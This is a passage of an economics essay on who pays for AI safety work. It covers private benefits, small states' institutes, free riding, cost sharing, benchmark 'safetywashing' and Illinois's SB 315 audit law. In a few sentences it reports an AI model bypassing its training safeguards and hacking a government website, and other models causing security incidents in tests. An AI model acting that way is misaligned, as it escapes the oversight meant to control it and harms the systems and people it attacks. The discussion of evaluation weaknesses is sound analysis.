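Even if customers' trust raises every developer's sales by the same percentage, it could do more than narrow the gap between small and large firms, because a large firm does not need to buy safety training again for each customer. Training that stops a chatbot from giving bad legal advice, for example, protects a firm's millionth customer as well as its first. In the case of the two Atlantises, private benefits could only narrow the gap because they had to be shared out among each one's citizens.

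Tsoy's equations show how much this matters. Each firm that uses an AI model pays to collect safety data, and accidents become rarer as the data accumulate. The amount of safety that a firm wants rises with the size of its market, *M*, in proportion to

*M*<sup>1/(1+*d*)</sup>,

where *d* measures how quickly more data reduce accidents. If *d* is 1, a firm in a market ten times as large wants only 3.2 times as much safety. The firm in the small market therefore spends about 3.2 times as much for each unit it sells, even though its gain from safety is proportional to its sales. If *d* is 0.1, it spends only about 1.2 times as much.

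Free riding can undo this reversal. In Tsoy's model, the company that supplies the AI model also trains it to be safe, and each firm that uses it reduces its own safety effort by the amount the supplier provides. Suppose *d* is 1, the firm in the large market wants 10 units of safety, and the firm in the small market wants 3.2. If the supplier provides 3 units, the large-market firm adds 7 and the small-market firm adds 0.2. Relative to market sizes of 10 and 1, their burdens are 0.7 and 0.2, so the larger firm again does more for its size. A small firm that adapts a well-tested model therefore has less reason to invest in safety than one that builds its own.

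A small seller may also gain more from a signal because it starts with less trust. Zou found that among people who knew of an assistant but did not use it, 60% ranked Gemini among their three most trusted, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 41% for Claude, so Claude had more room to gain trust. But use was associated with a larger increase in trust for Claude than for ChatGPT (35 percentage points against 24), and Zou argues that only wider use can close such a gap. If so, a free trial might help a small developer more than a safety certificate.

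Evidence from restaurants gives some support to the idea that signals help lesser-known sellers. An extra star in online reviews raises a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%. This effect comes from independent restaurants, and chains see none. But diners, unlike buyers of AI, can judge the product for themselves and correct a misleading review.

A label that guaranteed protection might sell better than one that did not. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which people bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the protection's theoretical value, and people who used AI personalisation bid more than the theory predicted. However, few real labels can offer such a guarantee, and this one, like the privacy features in Zou's survey, protected the buyers themselves.

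How large a private benefit a small firm needs to reverse the prediction depends on how important private benefits are to both firms. Suppose its rival is ten times its size. If the rival would spend half as much for private benefits alone as for the public benefit alone, the small firm's private benefit must be about 2.6 times the rival's, relative to size. If the rival would spend five times as much for private benefits as for the public benefit, 1.2 times is enough. So where companies invest in safety mostly for commercial reasons, even a modest advantage in private benefits for small firms could reverse the prediction.

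### Do seats and early access favour small states?

The cost of taking part in standards work is fixed, while the savings grow with the number of domestic companies. In the earlier example, an expert costs €200,000 a year and saves each company €10,000, so a country should send one if it has at least 20 such companies. The expert costs €10,000 per company in a country with 20 companies and €200 per company in a country with 1,000.

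Because of fixed costs, small actors that are just large enough to take part carry the heaviest burdens, while slightly smaller ones contribute nothing. This could help explain why Singapore has a well-funded institute and most small countries have none, although some countries without one, such as Denmark, are large enough to afford it.

Early access to AI models works in a similar way, but the fixed cost is much higher. Under the earlier assumptions (£20 million a year for a testing team, and £10 of prevented losses for every £1 million of GDP), the team pays for itself only in countries with a GDP of at least £2 trillion. If the warnings were ten times as valuable, a GDP of £200 billion would be enough. A country of that size would then carry a heavier burden than any larger country with a similar team. Access is last in the table because the higher value seems less likely, but nobody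 has measured how much an early warning saves.

Status is closer to a fixed gain, since an invitation or a committee chair may please a small country's government as much as a large one's. Small countries sometimes lead in activities that other governments admire, such as peacekeeping. In 2000, according to Buchholz and Sandler, Denmark spent a larger share of its GDP on peacekeeping than any other NATO ally, although its economy was only the 13th largest of 18. The other three leading contributors were the Netherlands, Norway and Italy, and Italy has a large economy. Buchholz and Sandler attribute the pattern mainly to political attitudes within these countries, so it is weak evidence that status motivated the spending.

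### Would the gains cover an institute or a safety team?

Singapore's institute costs an estimated S$10 million a year. Because Singapore is small, it receives little of the public benefit of the institute's work, so its private gains have to cover nearly the whole cost. One possible gain is extra investment. Suppose companies invest S$2 billion a year in AI in Singapore, and a tenth of any extra investment stays in the country as additional wages, profits and taxes. To cover its cost this way, the institute has to attract another S$100 million a year, an increase of 5%.

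Suppose a small developer with sales of $50 million hires ten safety researchers at $500,000 each, including computing power. If it keeps half of any extra sales as profit, it needs another $10 million in sales to pay for the team, an increase of 20%.

The least certain figure in each case is how much the safety work would increase investment or sales. The table starts from assumed increases of 1% for the institute and 5% for the developer, then varies each by a factor of ten.

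| | Singapore's institute | Small developer's safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | S$10 million | $5 million |
| Gain if investment rises by 1%, or sales by 5% | S$2 million | $1.25 million |
| Gain if the effect is ten times as large | S$20 million | $12.5 million |
| Gain if the effect is a tenth as large | S$0.2 million | $0.125 million |

In both cases, the answer depends on the size of the effect. Under the first assumption, the gain covers a fifth of the institute's cost and a quarter of the team's. If the effect is ten times as large, the gain covers both costs at least twice over. The higher figures seem optimistic. It would be surprising if an institute alone increased investment by 10%, and for sales to rise by 50%, a developer would need customers who cared about safety nearly as much as about what the model can do.

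Several benefits together might be enough to reverse the prediction. If 50 of the developer's other researchers also each accept $50,000 less in pay because the company takes safety seriously, the developer saves $2.5 million and then needs only 10% more in sales. Similarly, the institute might bring Singapore investment, early warnings and influence over standards.

A private benefit that covers a small developer's costs does not by itself reverse the burdens, because a large developer may benefit too. A developer with sales of $5 billion needs only 0.2% more in sales to pay for ten researchers, so it is more likely than the small developer to hire them. If both hire ten and spend nothing else on safety, the small developer's burden is 100 times as heavy. But if the large developer finds that a larger team brings in more customers, it may hire a thousand researchers, which would make the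 burdens equal.

### Do private benefits justify more than a token contribution?

Many private benefits reward an actor for contributing at all but add little if it contributes more. Suppose any country that spends $1 million on AI safety gets a seat worth $10 million to it. The seat justifies spending the first million, but even a seat worth $100 million would give the country no reason to spend more, because further spending wouldn't increase the benefit. A private benefit can therefore exceed an institute's whole budget without explaining why the budget is so large.

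Membership of the international network of institutes doesn't seem to depend on how much a country spends. Canada's institute has a much smaller budget than Britain's, yet both countries have a seat. Hosting a meeting can also bring recognition cheaply. Singapore's 2025 conference produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which sets out research on building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after release. The document carries Singapore's name whether or not Singapore pays for any of that research, though nobody has measured what the country gained from it.

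Even a large private benefit may not encourage countries to contribute more than the minimum needed to receive it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for an international organisation that would certify countries whose AI rules meet its standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. These restrictions could seriously harm a small country that imports its AI, so it would have a strong reason to meet the standards but none to exceed them. The same paper discusses sharing AI resources with countries that are not at the forefront of AI. That would encourage larger contributions only if countries that contributed more also received more.

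Customers, too, may reward one visible act without rewarding a larger safety budget. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it gave up a deal worth up to $200 million, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*. At $20 a month, about 830,000 new subscribers would replace that sum within a year. The company said more than a million people a day signed up for Claude that week, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). In Zou's survey, 23% of Claude's users paid for a personal plan. If the same share of the new users paid, four days of sign-ups would bring in enough subscribers to replace the deal.

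This calculation is too favourable to Anthropic, because some of these people would have joined anyway and others may have left within days. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year, and part of that growth came before the dispute. Anthropic also warned of losses far greater than one contract. Even if the refusal paid for itself, the new customers were responding to a public dispute, and nothing suggests that they would have noticed if the company had then doubled its spending on safety research.

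The objection is weaker when an actor has to keep contributing to keep the benefit. An employer that closes its safety team may lose the researchers who accepted lower pay to work near it. An institute that stops writing new tests will soon have little to offer developers, because the old tests become too easy for newer models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes tests of advanced AI as public goods whose makers capture only part of their value. If a test is worth $10 million in total and costs $2 million to make, its maker has to capture a fifth of the value to break even. If more capable models require a harder test that is worth the same but costs $4 million, the maker has to capture two-fifths. Access to unreleased models can provide part of that return, but the institute has to spend more and more to keep it.

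Competing for status can also justify more than a token contribution, but only if those who confer the status compare how much governments spend on safety. The choice of summit hosts gives little sign that they do.

Staff and access therefore seem the most likely to sustain a large contribution. Seats and status seem the most likely to make a small state's burden heavier than a large one's, but they don't explain large budgets well. A seat might justify the $111,000 that a country with a GDP of $300 billion needs to spend to match the American government's burden. It probably doesn't justify the S$10 million a year that Singapore appears to spend on its institute, unless the institute also brings in investment or the government has other reasons to pay.

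## What else could explain large contributions by small actors?

Singapore's spending on its institute may have causes other than private benefits. Even in the joint-product model, an actor contributes more if it values the public benefit more, if it produces more of that benefit per unit of effort, or if someone else covers part of the cost.

### Do some governments simply worry more?

A government that takes AI risk more seriously values the public benefit more, so it contributes more even if it gets nothing else in return. Buchholz and Sandler use this reasoning to explain why Sweden, Denmark and Norway give a much larger share of their GDP in foreign aid than the United States does. They attribute the difference to a sense of moral obligation.

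The British government is the best AI example. In October 2026 it promised its AI Security Institute (AISI) another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to growing concern after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused security incidents during tests. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Other governments could read the same news, so concern explains Britain's heavier burden only if the British worried more than others or acted more readily on their worries.

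Opinion surveys and parliamentary debates could show whether they did, but only those from before the spending decision, because a government that has just founded an institute has a reason to emphasise the danger.

### Can spending figures tell skill from concern?

When the poorest of Buchholz and Sandler's three contributors was the most productive, the three gave 4/9, 1/6 and none of their incomes, from poorest to richest. The pattern was nearly the same when the poorest instead had the strongest taste for the public good, with shares of 2/5, 1/10 and none.

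The two patterns are similar because taste and productivity have the same effect on how much a contributor keeps for itself. A contributor with taste *t* and productivity *a* has private consumption of *G*/(*at*), where *G* is the total amount of the public good. For a given total, a contributor that is twice as productive keeps as much as one that cares twice as much, so a researcher can't tell them apart from spending figures alone.

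Comparing output with spending can distinguish differences in productivity from differences in tastes. In the productivity example, the poorest contributor supplies four-fifths of the public good for four-sevenths of the money. When only tastes differ, it supplies two-thirds of the good for two-thirds of the money.

AISI might be an unusually productive contributor. It has a large technical staff, and the UK government points out that Britain has four of the world's top ten universities. To test this explanation, researchers would have to compare what similar tests cost at different institutes. Buchholz and Sandler made a similar rough check for peacekeeping, where Denmark carried the heaviest burden in NATO. They ruled out productivity because they found no evidence that some allies' soldiers were better trained than others'. For AI, the comparison would need to cover an institute's first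 months, because an institute that has tested 30 models may have gained its skill through its large budget.

### Does exposure give a small country a reason to pay?

A country can be vulnerable to AI accidents without building any AI. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. That month, a British government spokesperson told IT Pro that no country could tackle such risks alone (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

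This is a good reason to want other countries to contribute, but a weaker reason to contribute oneself. The farmers were all exposed to low crop prices, and none of them paid the dues. Exposure explains a large contribution if the country's effort protects that country more than others, or if its example persuades others to join. Israel's military spending fits the first case. According to Buchholz and Sandler, Israel spent 5.2% of its GDP on its armed forces in 2014, while the United States spent 3.5%. Israel had hostile neighbours, and its forces could also defend the region more efficiently than American forces sent from far away.

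Australia's AI safety institute was backing a British-led research fund, the Alignment Project, by February 2026, months before the hack became public, so the hack doesn't explain that contribution. But if exposure matters, Australia's spending should now grow faster than that of similar countries that have had no such attack, and more of it should go towards preventing attacks of this kind.

### Can a large actor push the cost onto a small one?

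The two Atlantises chose their defence spending at the same time. *Successful Leadership in Global Public Good Provision* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2016) notes that in the standard model, a self-interested actor that moves first contributes less than it would if everyone chose at once, because it can leave more for later movers to contribute.

In the Atlantis example, if Big Atlantis could commit itself to buying no defence, Little Atlantis would buy the 4 units that it would buy alone. If we add up the value of each small increment, those 4 units are worth 40 to Big Atlantis, which gets them for nothing. The 8 units that Big Atlantis would otherwise buy are worth 64 to it but cost 32, a net gain of 32. The commitment would therefore leave Big Atlantis better off by 8, but Little Atlantis would carry the whole burden and the alliance would have half as much defence.

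The commitment is hard to keep because Big Atlantis will want to buy more once Little Atlantis has bought its 4 units. Another unit is then worth 8 to Big Atlantis and costs only 4. If Little Atlantis expects this, it will wait. Olson and Zeckhauser likewise doubted that a large ally could credibly threaten to withdraw.

Small actors may also contribute because a large one criticises or threatens them, though the evidence from NATO is mixed. Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024), in *Transatlantic Shakedown*, compared American presidents' statements with allies' defence spending and concluded that negative language was at best ineffective and might do harm in the long run. But Kiratli, in *What Americans really think when European allies don't cooperate*, argues that European leaders agreed to the 5% target in 2025 largely to satisfy American demands. Both may be right, since a threat to abandon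 an ally is stronger than a complaint, and the 5% target is a promise for 2035 that allies have yet to meet.

There is little sign that the United States is pressing other countries in a comparable way to spend more on AI safety. If it began to, and pressure explained their contributions, spending would rise after the demand, rise most in the countries that depend most on the United States, and fall back when the demand ended. Avoiding a punishment is technically a private benefit, but it comes from the large actor's policy and not from the safety work.

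### Who really pays?

Some contributions, such as the Alignment Project, look large because they include other people's money. The project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million and grew to its present size as new backers joined, according to the AI Security Institute. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that supports the project, also lists up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory depends even more on outsiders. HM Treasury is putting in £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have offered credits with a combined face value of up to twice that amount.

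Outside funding is the easiest rival explanation to check. Researchers can see whether the burden is still heavy after subtracting the outside money, or whether the work stops when a funder leaves. Outside funding cannot explain all of Britain's burden, because AISI's own budget comes from the British government.

### When does the explanation become circular?

If every contribution counted as evidence of an unseen private benefit, no pattern of spending could contradict the joint-product model. For example, one could explain why Singapore pays for an institute and Denmark does not by assuming that Singapore values status more.

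This mistake is easy to make because the theory doesn't clearly separate private benefits from concern. Buchholz and Sandler treat private benefits as one source of a stronger preference for the public good, and they include the "warm glow" people may feel when they give to charity. A minister who funds safety research out of fear for humanity may well feel good about it. If that feeling counts, concern about AI becomes a private benefit, and the main rival explanation becomes part of the joint-product model. Buchholz and Sandler also say that old grievances raised Greece's and Turkey's preferences for defence, and then use the joint-product model to explain the same case.

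To avoid the problem, researchers should count only benefits they can observe separately from the contribution, such as sales, salaries, investment, committee posts and access to models. They should also measure these benefits before the contribution, or find cases where the benefits changed for reasons unrelated to concern about safety. For example, they could use 2022 figures on AI exports and foreign investment to predict which countries would found an institute by the end of 2024, then count the wrong predictions. The F-test on NATO data cannot replace such a prediction because it does not identify the benefit.

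### What happened when Britain lost access to new models?

In 2026 the British government lost part of a private benefit, apparently for reasons largely unrelated to its own concern about AI. In June, the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that after two weeks the US government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" firms, but only American ones. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although it had given similar American organisations access. IT Pro describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

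More restrictions seemed likely later that month. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test either company's new models. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to hold them back until an American review was complete.

If Britain had funded AISI mainly to get early access, losing some of that access should have made it less willing to pay. Instead, the Treasury announced the extra £120 million on 24 October. This is only weak evidence against access as the main motive, because the loss was partial and brief. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and in October the AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Concern about AI was also rising in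 those weeks, and the government may have spent more to secure its access.

Access is a poor benefit to use for this test because testers also need it for their work. They achieve less without a model to test, so the skill explanation also predicts that losing access would lead to a cut in spending. A benefit that does not affect the work, such as hosting a summit, would be better. Switzerland will host one in June 2027. If its spending on AI safety rises before the summit and falls afterwards, status was probably part of the motive.

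### Do contributors prefer work that others can see?

A government that contributes for status should prefer visible work to equally useful work that nobody notices. The conference behind *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* was highly visible because it brought together scientists from many countries. Maintaining test software or privately telling a developer about a weakness might do as much good without attracting attention.

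Independent experts could rate the usefulness of many projects without knowing who paid for them, and researchers could then count each project's news coverage. If a government spends more on projects with more coverage than on others with the same rating, it probably values the attention. Because several institutes have been renamed, researchers could also make a cruder comparison of spending on work labelled "safety" before and after the word fell out of favour.

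Visibility can itself make work more useful, because other people can learn from a published test, and the experts would have to allow for this. The method would also miss some private benefits. For example, a developer may reward an institute with access for reporting a weakness discreetly, so a government that wants access has a reason to do work that the public doesn't see.

### Do contributors give more when others give more?

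An actor may give more when others do because its private and public benefits are complements, but this pattern does not prove that private benefits are the cause. Buchholz and Sandler describe other causes in their paper on leadership. People may feel guilty about giving less than others, they may learn from a pioneer that the work is cheaper or more useful than they thought, or the public benefit may not be a simple sum of the contributions.

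If guilt is the motive, a follower that gives less than the leader should respond strongly when the leader increases its contribution, but one that already gives more may feel exploited and resent the leader. If the contributions are complements, the response should not depend on who gives more. If the follower is learning from the leader, the response should be strongest early on, when nobody knows how well the work will go.

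The growth of the Alignment Project looks like a positive response, since new backers arrived after others had given. The new backers may have felt obliged to join, learned that the project was well run, or wanted to be seen alongside the existing backers. They may also have moved money from other safety research, in which case total funding for safety research rose by less than £12 million.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts if nothing else changes.

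| Explanation | If a private benefit disappears | Visible or invisible work? | If others give more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private benefits | Gives less | Visible, if it wants status or customers | Cuts back less, or gives more |
| Stronger concern | No change | Whichever is more useful | Gives less |
| Lower cost or greater skill | No change, unless the benefit helped with the work | Whichever it does best | Gives less |
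| Greater exposure | No change | Whichever protects it best | Gives less, unless only its own work protects it |
| Pressure from a large actor | No change while the pressure lasts | Whatever the large actor can see | Depends on what the large actor demands |
| Outside funders | No change while the money lasts | Whatever the funders want | Depends on the funders |

### Why are ten institutes too few?

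Suppose researchers measured a private benefit for each of the international network's ten members, and its true correlation with burden was 0.4, which is fairly strong for social science. Their study would have only about a 20% chance of finding a significant result at the usual 5% level. It would need about 47 members for an 80% chance.

Waiting a few years for more data helps only a little, because an institute's budget is usually close to the previous year's. If the correlation between any two years' budgets is 0.9, three years of data from ten institutes provide about as much information as 11 independent observations, at least about causes that hardly change, such as a country's size. Events like the PHP emergency also affect every country at once, so they give researchers little basis for comparing countries. Researchers may learn more from a few detailed cases in which one country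 gained or lost a benefit and a similar country did not than from a correlation.

### What if several explanations are true?

The explanations can also work together, and then it makes little sense to ask which one is responsible. In Buchholz and Sandler's examples, the smaller contributor carries the heavier burden only if its taste multiplied by its productivity exceeds the larger one's by a factor greater than the ratio of their sizes. The American economy is about 7.5 times the size of the British one. If the British cared three times as much as the Americans and were three times as productive, the product would be nine times as large, which is enough. Without either advantage, it would be only three times as large, and the British would no longer carry the heavier burden. Someone who studied only one advantage would therefore attribute the whole effect to it.

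People's stated motives are also unreliable, because they choose arguments their audience will accept. An official who fears an AI catastrophe may have to persuade a finance ministry that cares more about growth. The British government's case for AISI is full of private benefits. HM Treasury says its security package will give investors confidence and encourage businesses to adopt AI. When the government announced new money for the Alignment Project, the AI minister called lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption. techUK, which had asked for more AISI funding in its budget submission, praises the institute as a source of influence.

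These statements do not show that private benefits motivated the people who proposed the spending. But if the Treasury agreed to pay only because it expected growth, the contribution still depended on the expected private benefit. Researchers would therefore need to interview both the officials who asked for the money and those who approved it, and the two groups might truthfully give different reasons.

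## Do contributions made for private benefit make AI safer?

A government that funds an AI safety institute to attract investors may protect the public just as well as one that funds it out of fear. The motive matters less to everyone else than what the money buys and how that combines with others' efforts.

### When does a small actor's effort count?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that contributions add up, a pattern known as summation. Shared data on AI incidents come close to this, because a report of a new kind of failure is equally useful to other developers whether it comes from a start-up or from Google.

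The two exceptions that Blomquist and colleagues describe are best shot and weakest link. Under best shot, only the largest effort matters, so once one team has made a research breakthrough, the runner-up's work adds nothing. Under weakest link, only the smallest effort matters, so the least careful frontier developer can undo its rivals' precautions.

Suppose three actors supply 8, 3 and 1 units of effort. The table shows how much safety everyone gets if one of them adds a unit.

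| Who adds a unit? | Summation | Best shot | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| The actor with 8 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| The actor with 3 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| The actor with 1 | 13 | 8 | 2 |

The actor with 3 units resembles a small state that does more than its neighbours. Its extra unit helps only under summation.

A small state without an AI industry is unlikely to be the weakest link, but it could become home to one. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with less burdensome rules. Refusing to become such a place may do more for safety than a small research budget, and the state loses only the business it turns away.

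### Does a reward for the small actor raise the total?

In the Atlantis example, a unit of defence costs 4, and Big Atlantis buys 8 units while Little Atlantis buys none. Suppose Little Atlantis can win a committee seat worth 9 to it by supplying 2 more units than it otherwise would. The result depends on how the units combine.

| How efforts combine | Units without the seat (Big, Little) | Units with the seat (Big, Little) | Protection before and after |
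|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 8, 0 | 6, 2 | 8, 8 |
| Best shot | 8, 0 | 8, 2 | 8, 8 |
| Weakest link | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |

Under summation, Big Atlantis cuts back by the 2 units that its ally supplies, though it would cut back less if its own effort also gave it a private benefit. Under best shot, the ally's 2 units are wasted because only the largest contribution counts, and Big Atlantis already supplies 8.

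Under weakest link, neither country gains by supplying more than the other. Little Atlantis is willing to pay for 4 units, so Big Atlantis stops there too. (They could get stuck at a lower level, but the table shows the case where they don't.) When the private benefit of the seat leads Little Atlantis to supply 6 units, Big Atlantis matches it, because each further unit is worth more to it than the 4 it costs. Even without the seat, Little Atlantis carries twice Big Atlantis's burden relative to its size, because both have to supply the same amount.

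Under best shot, the outcome can be worse than the table suggests. If a more valuable seat led Little Atlantis to supply 4 units, Big Atlantis would have to pay 32 to supply 8 units itself, but raising protection from 4 to 8 would be worth only 24 to it. It would therefore contribute nothing, and protection would fall from 8 to 4. This is an extreme case, because a large laboratory can usually build on a small one's published results instead of starting again.

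There is no clear sign that governments are cutting back on AI safety in this way. The American government requested a larger budget for its AI centre while Britain was spending far more on its own, though it might have requested even more if Britain had spent less. Companies may be more likely than governments to cut back. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for free, so a developer could do less testing of its own, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

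### What work earns the most credit?

Suppose a small state can spend $1 million either on maintaining widely used test software or on a summit that ends in a declaration. The software would prevent $3 million of harm worldwide and the summit $0.5 million, and the state would receive 1% of either benefit. But its government would value the credit for the software at only $0.2 million and the credit for the summit at $1.2 million.

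The software therefore returns $0.23 million to the state and the summit returns about $1.2 million, so the state holds the summit. Without the credit it would choose neither, so the private benefit has made AI slightly safer. But the summit costs twice as much as the harm it prevents, and if status is rival, much of the credit the state gains is a loss to other countries.

Real summits can do better than the one in this example. The Bletchley summit, for instance, prompted the *International AI Safety Report*. A summit whose declaration commits nobody to further work is closer to the example.

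### Do safety tests measure safety?

Developers can also earn credit by publishing good scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether these scores reflect safety work or just more capable models. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 general tests, in subjects such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into a single capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher results meant safer behaviour.

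| Benchmark | What a good score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −0.50 |
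| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A developer could therefore train a larger model for purely commercial reasons and present its higher ETHICS score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The improvement may be real, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer to use. But the developer would have made it anyway, so it is not an extra contribution. In the last two rows, more capable models tended to do worse, which is the opposite problem.

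These models are now old, but newer evidence suggests the problem remains. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. A model's accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was more closely related to its results on reasoning tests than to its results on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently, so a developer can choose a benchmark that makes its model look good.

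A score can even reward a model that makes no judgement at all. The benchmark R-Judge shows a model records of what AI agents have done and asks whether each record is safe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

2π ÷ (1 + π).

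In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so this model would score 0.69. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 real models, and five scored lower.

They also compared 18 models on several tests of agent safety. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. This may be partly because it was too weak to finish the tasks. On R-Judge, it came last at recognising harmless records, getting only 4% right. Wang and colleagues point out that the tests measure different behaviour, so disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. But a good score on one test can't establish that an agent is safe.

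None of these studies shows that developers choose tests to mislead. Developers may use familiar benchmarks because customers expect them or because they are easy to run. Whatever their motive, the effect on the public is much the same, because developers put effort into raising scores that are weak evidence of the danger.

Rules can also produce symbolic compliance, in which a company satisfies the wording of a requirement without reducing the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that critics of insurers as private regulators have documented insurers encouraging policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. These cases show that symbolic compliance happens, but not how common it would be among AI developers.

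### Can self-interest outlast political enthusiasm?

A contribution can be useful whatever its motive. Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, would work just as well if ministers had paid for it only to impress investors. Once researchers publish a method, others can keep using it even if its funder loses interest.

Private benefits may also keep safety work going when government policy changes. A 2023 US executive order required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government, but Grey and Segerie note that this requirement ended after a change of administration. A company that tests its models to keep its customers still has a reason to test them after such a change.

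But private benefits can disappear too. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, which no law required it to keep, and "safety" lost some of its diplomatic appeal within about a year of the first AI safety institutes opening. Self-interest is a dependable motive only where the benefit lasts, as when a bank will not buy a model without evidence of how it handles data.

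### Could access reward useful work?

One way to improve the incentives is to offer a private benefit only to contributors. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a jointly funded "Safety Project" that would attract researchers with exceptional computing power and access to models. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone. It could license its other commercially valuable inventions cheaply to member states, which would give countries a reason to join.

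This division is sensible because withholding the safety findings would leave the weakest link no stronger. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may invest less in safety research if others expect them to bear the costs and share the results. The division may also help with this problem, since inventions that members can sell or use would repay part of the cost.

Giving every member a licence rewards joining but not contributing more. To encourage larger contributions, the project could allocate computing time or committee seats according to the work each member has done. It would need to count useful work, such as tests that other institutes have adopted, or members would again choose the work that looks best.

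The large actors' share would fall if small states wanted these rewards more than large ones did. That seems likely, because the United States and China already have their own frontier models. For the same reason, access to such models would do little to increase either country's effort.

### Who would gain from sharing the cost?

Governments could instead agree to split the cost of new safety work by fixed percentages, as NATO's members did for infrastructure. This can work without any private benefit. Suppose Big Atlantis pays two-thirds of the cost of each unit and Little Atlantis pays a third. A unit then costs Big Atlantis 2.67 and Little Atlantis 1.33, and both want 9⅓ units in total, which is also the best amount for the two together.

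Little Atlantis would still refuse if the percentages applied to every unit, because it used to get 8 units free and would now pay about 12.4 for extra protection worth about 2.2. Both countries gain if they share only the cost of the additional 1⅓ units. Little Atlantis then pays 1.8 for the extra protection worth 2.2, and Big Atlantis pays 3.6 for protection worth 4.4. This eliminates the shortfall, even though Big Atlantis's share of the total cost falls only from 100% to 95%.

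The weakness of this arrangement is that Big Atlantis has a reason to claim that work it would have done anyway is new. Governments would find this hard to police in AI safety because there is no agreed measure of contributions. They could reduce the problem by sharing the cost of something specific that does not yet exist, such as an international database of AI incidents.

### What happens when safety work is compulsory?

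Illinois has chosen to compel large AI developers to have their safety practices audited. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes it as the first US law to require annual independent audits of this kind. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and take in more than $500 million a year. From 2028, these companies must publish a safety framework and pay outsiders to check that they follow it. The public will see redacted summaries of the audits, while a state emergency agency and the attorney general will get the full reports, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

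The law reduces an audit's private benefit as a signal, because an audit no longer sets a careful developer apart once every large developer has one. But a careful developer also stops losing money to rivals that skip the audit. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Protection from such rivals may help explain their support, though they may also have expected to meet most of the requirements anyway.

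SB 315 is designed to raise the large actors' share, since small developers need no audit. Among the companies it covers, however, the smallest bear the heaviest burden relative to revenue. If an audit costs $4 million, as in the earlier example, it equals 0.8% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.01% for one with $40 billion.

The law could reach many of the weakest links. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains that the law covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in Illinois, wherever the company is based. A careless developer below the revenue threshold would still be exempt from the audits. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 72 hours, but other developers can learn from these reports only if officials pass on the lessons.

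Symbolic compliance remains possible because each company writes the framework that its auditors check, and a vague framework is easier to follow. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The penalties are small for the largest companies, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent. When the bill passed, CBS News reported a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation, which a company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about every 40 minutes.

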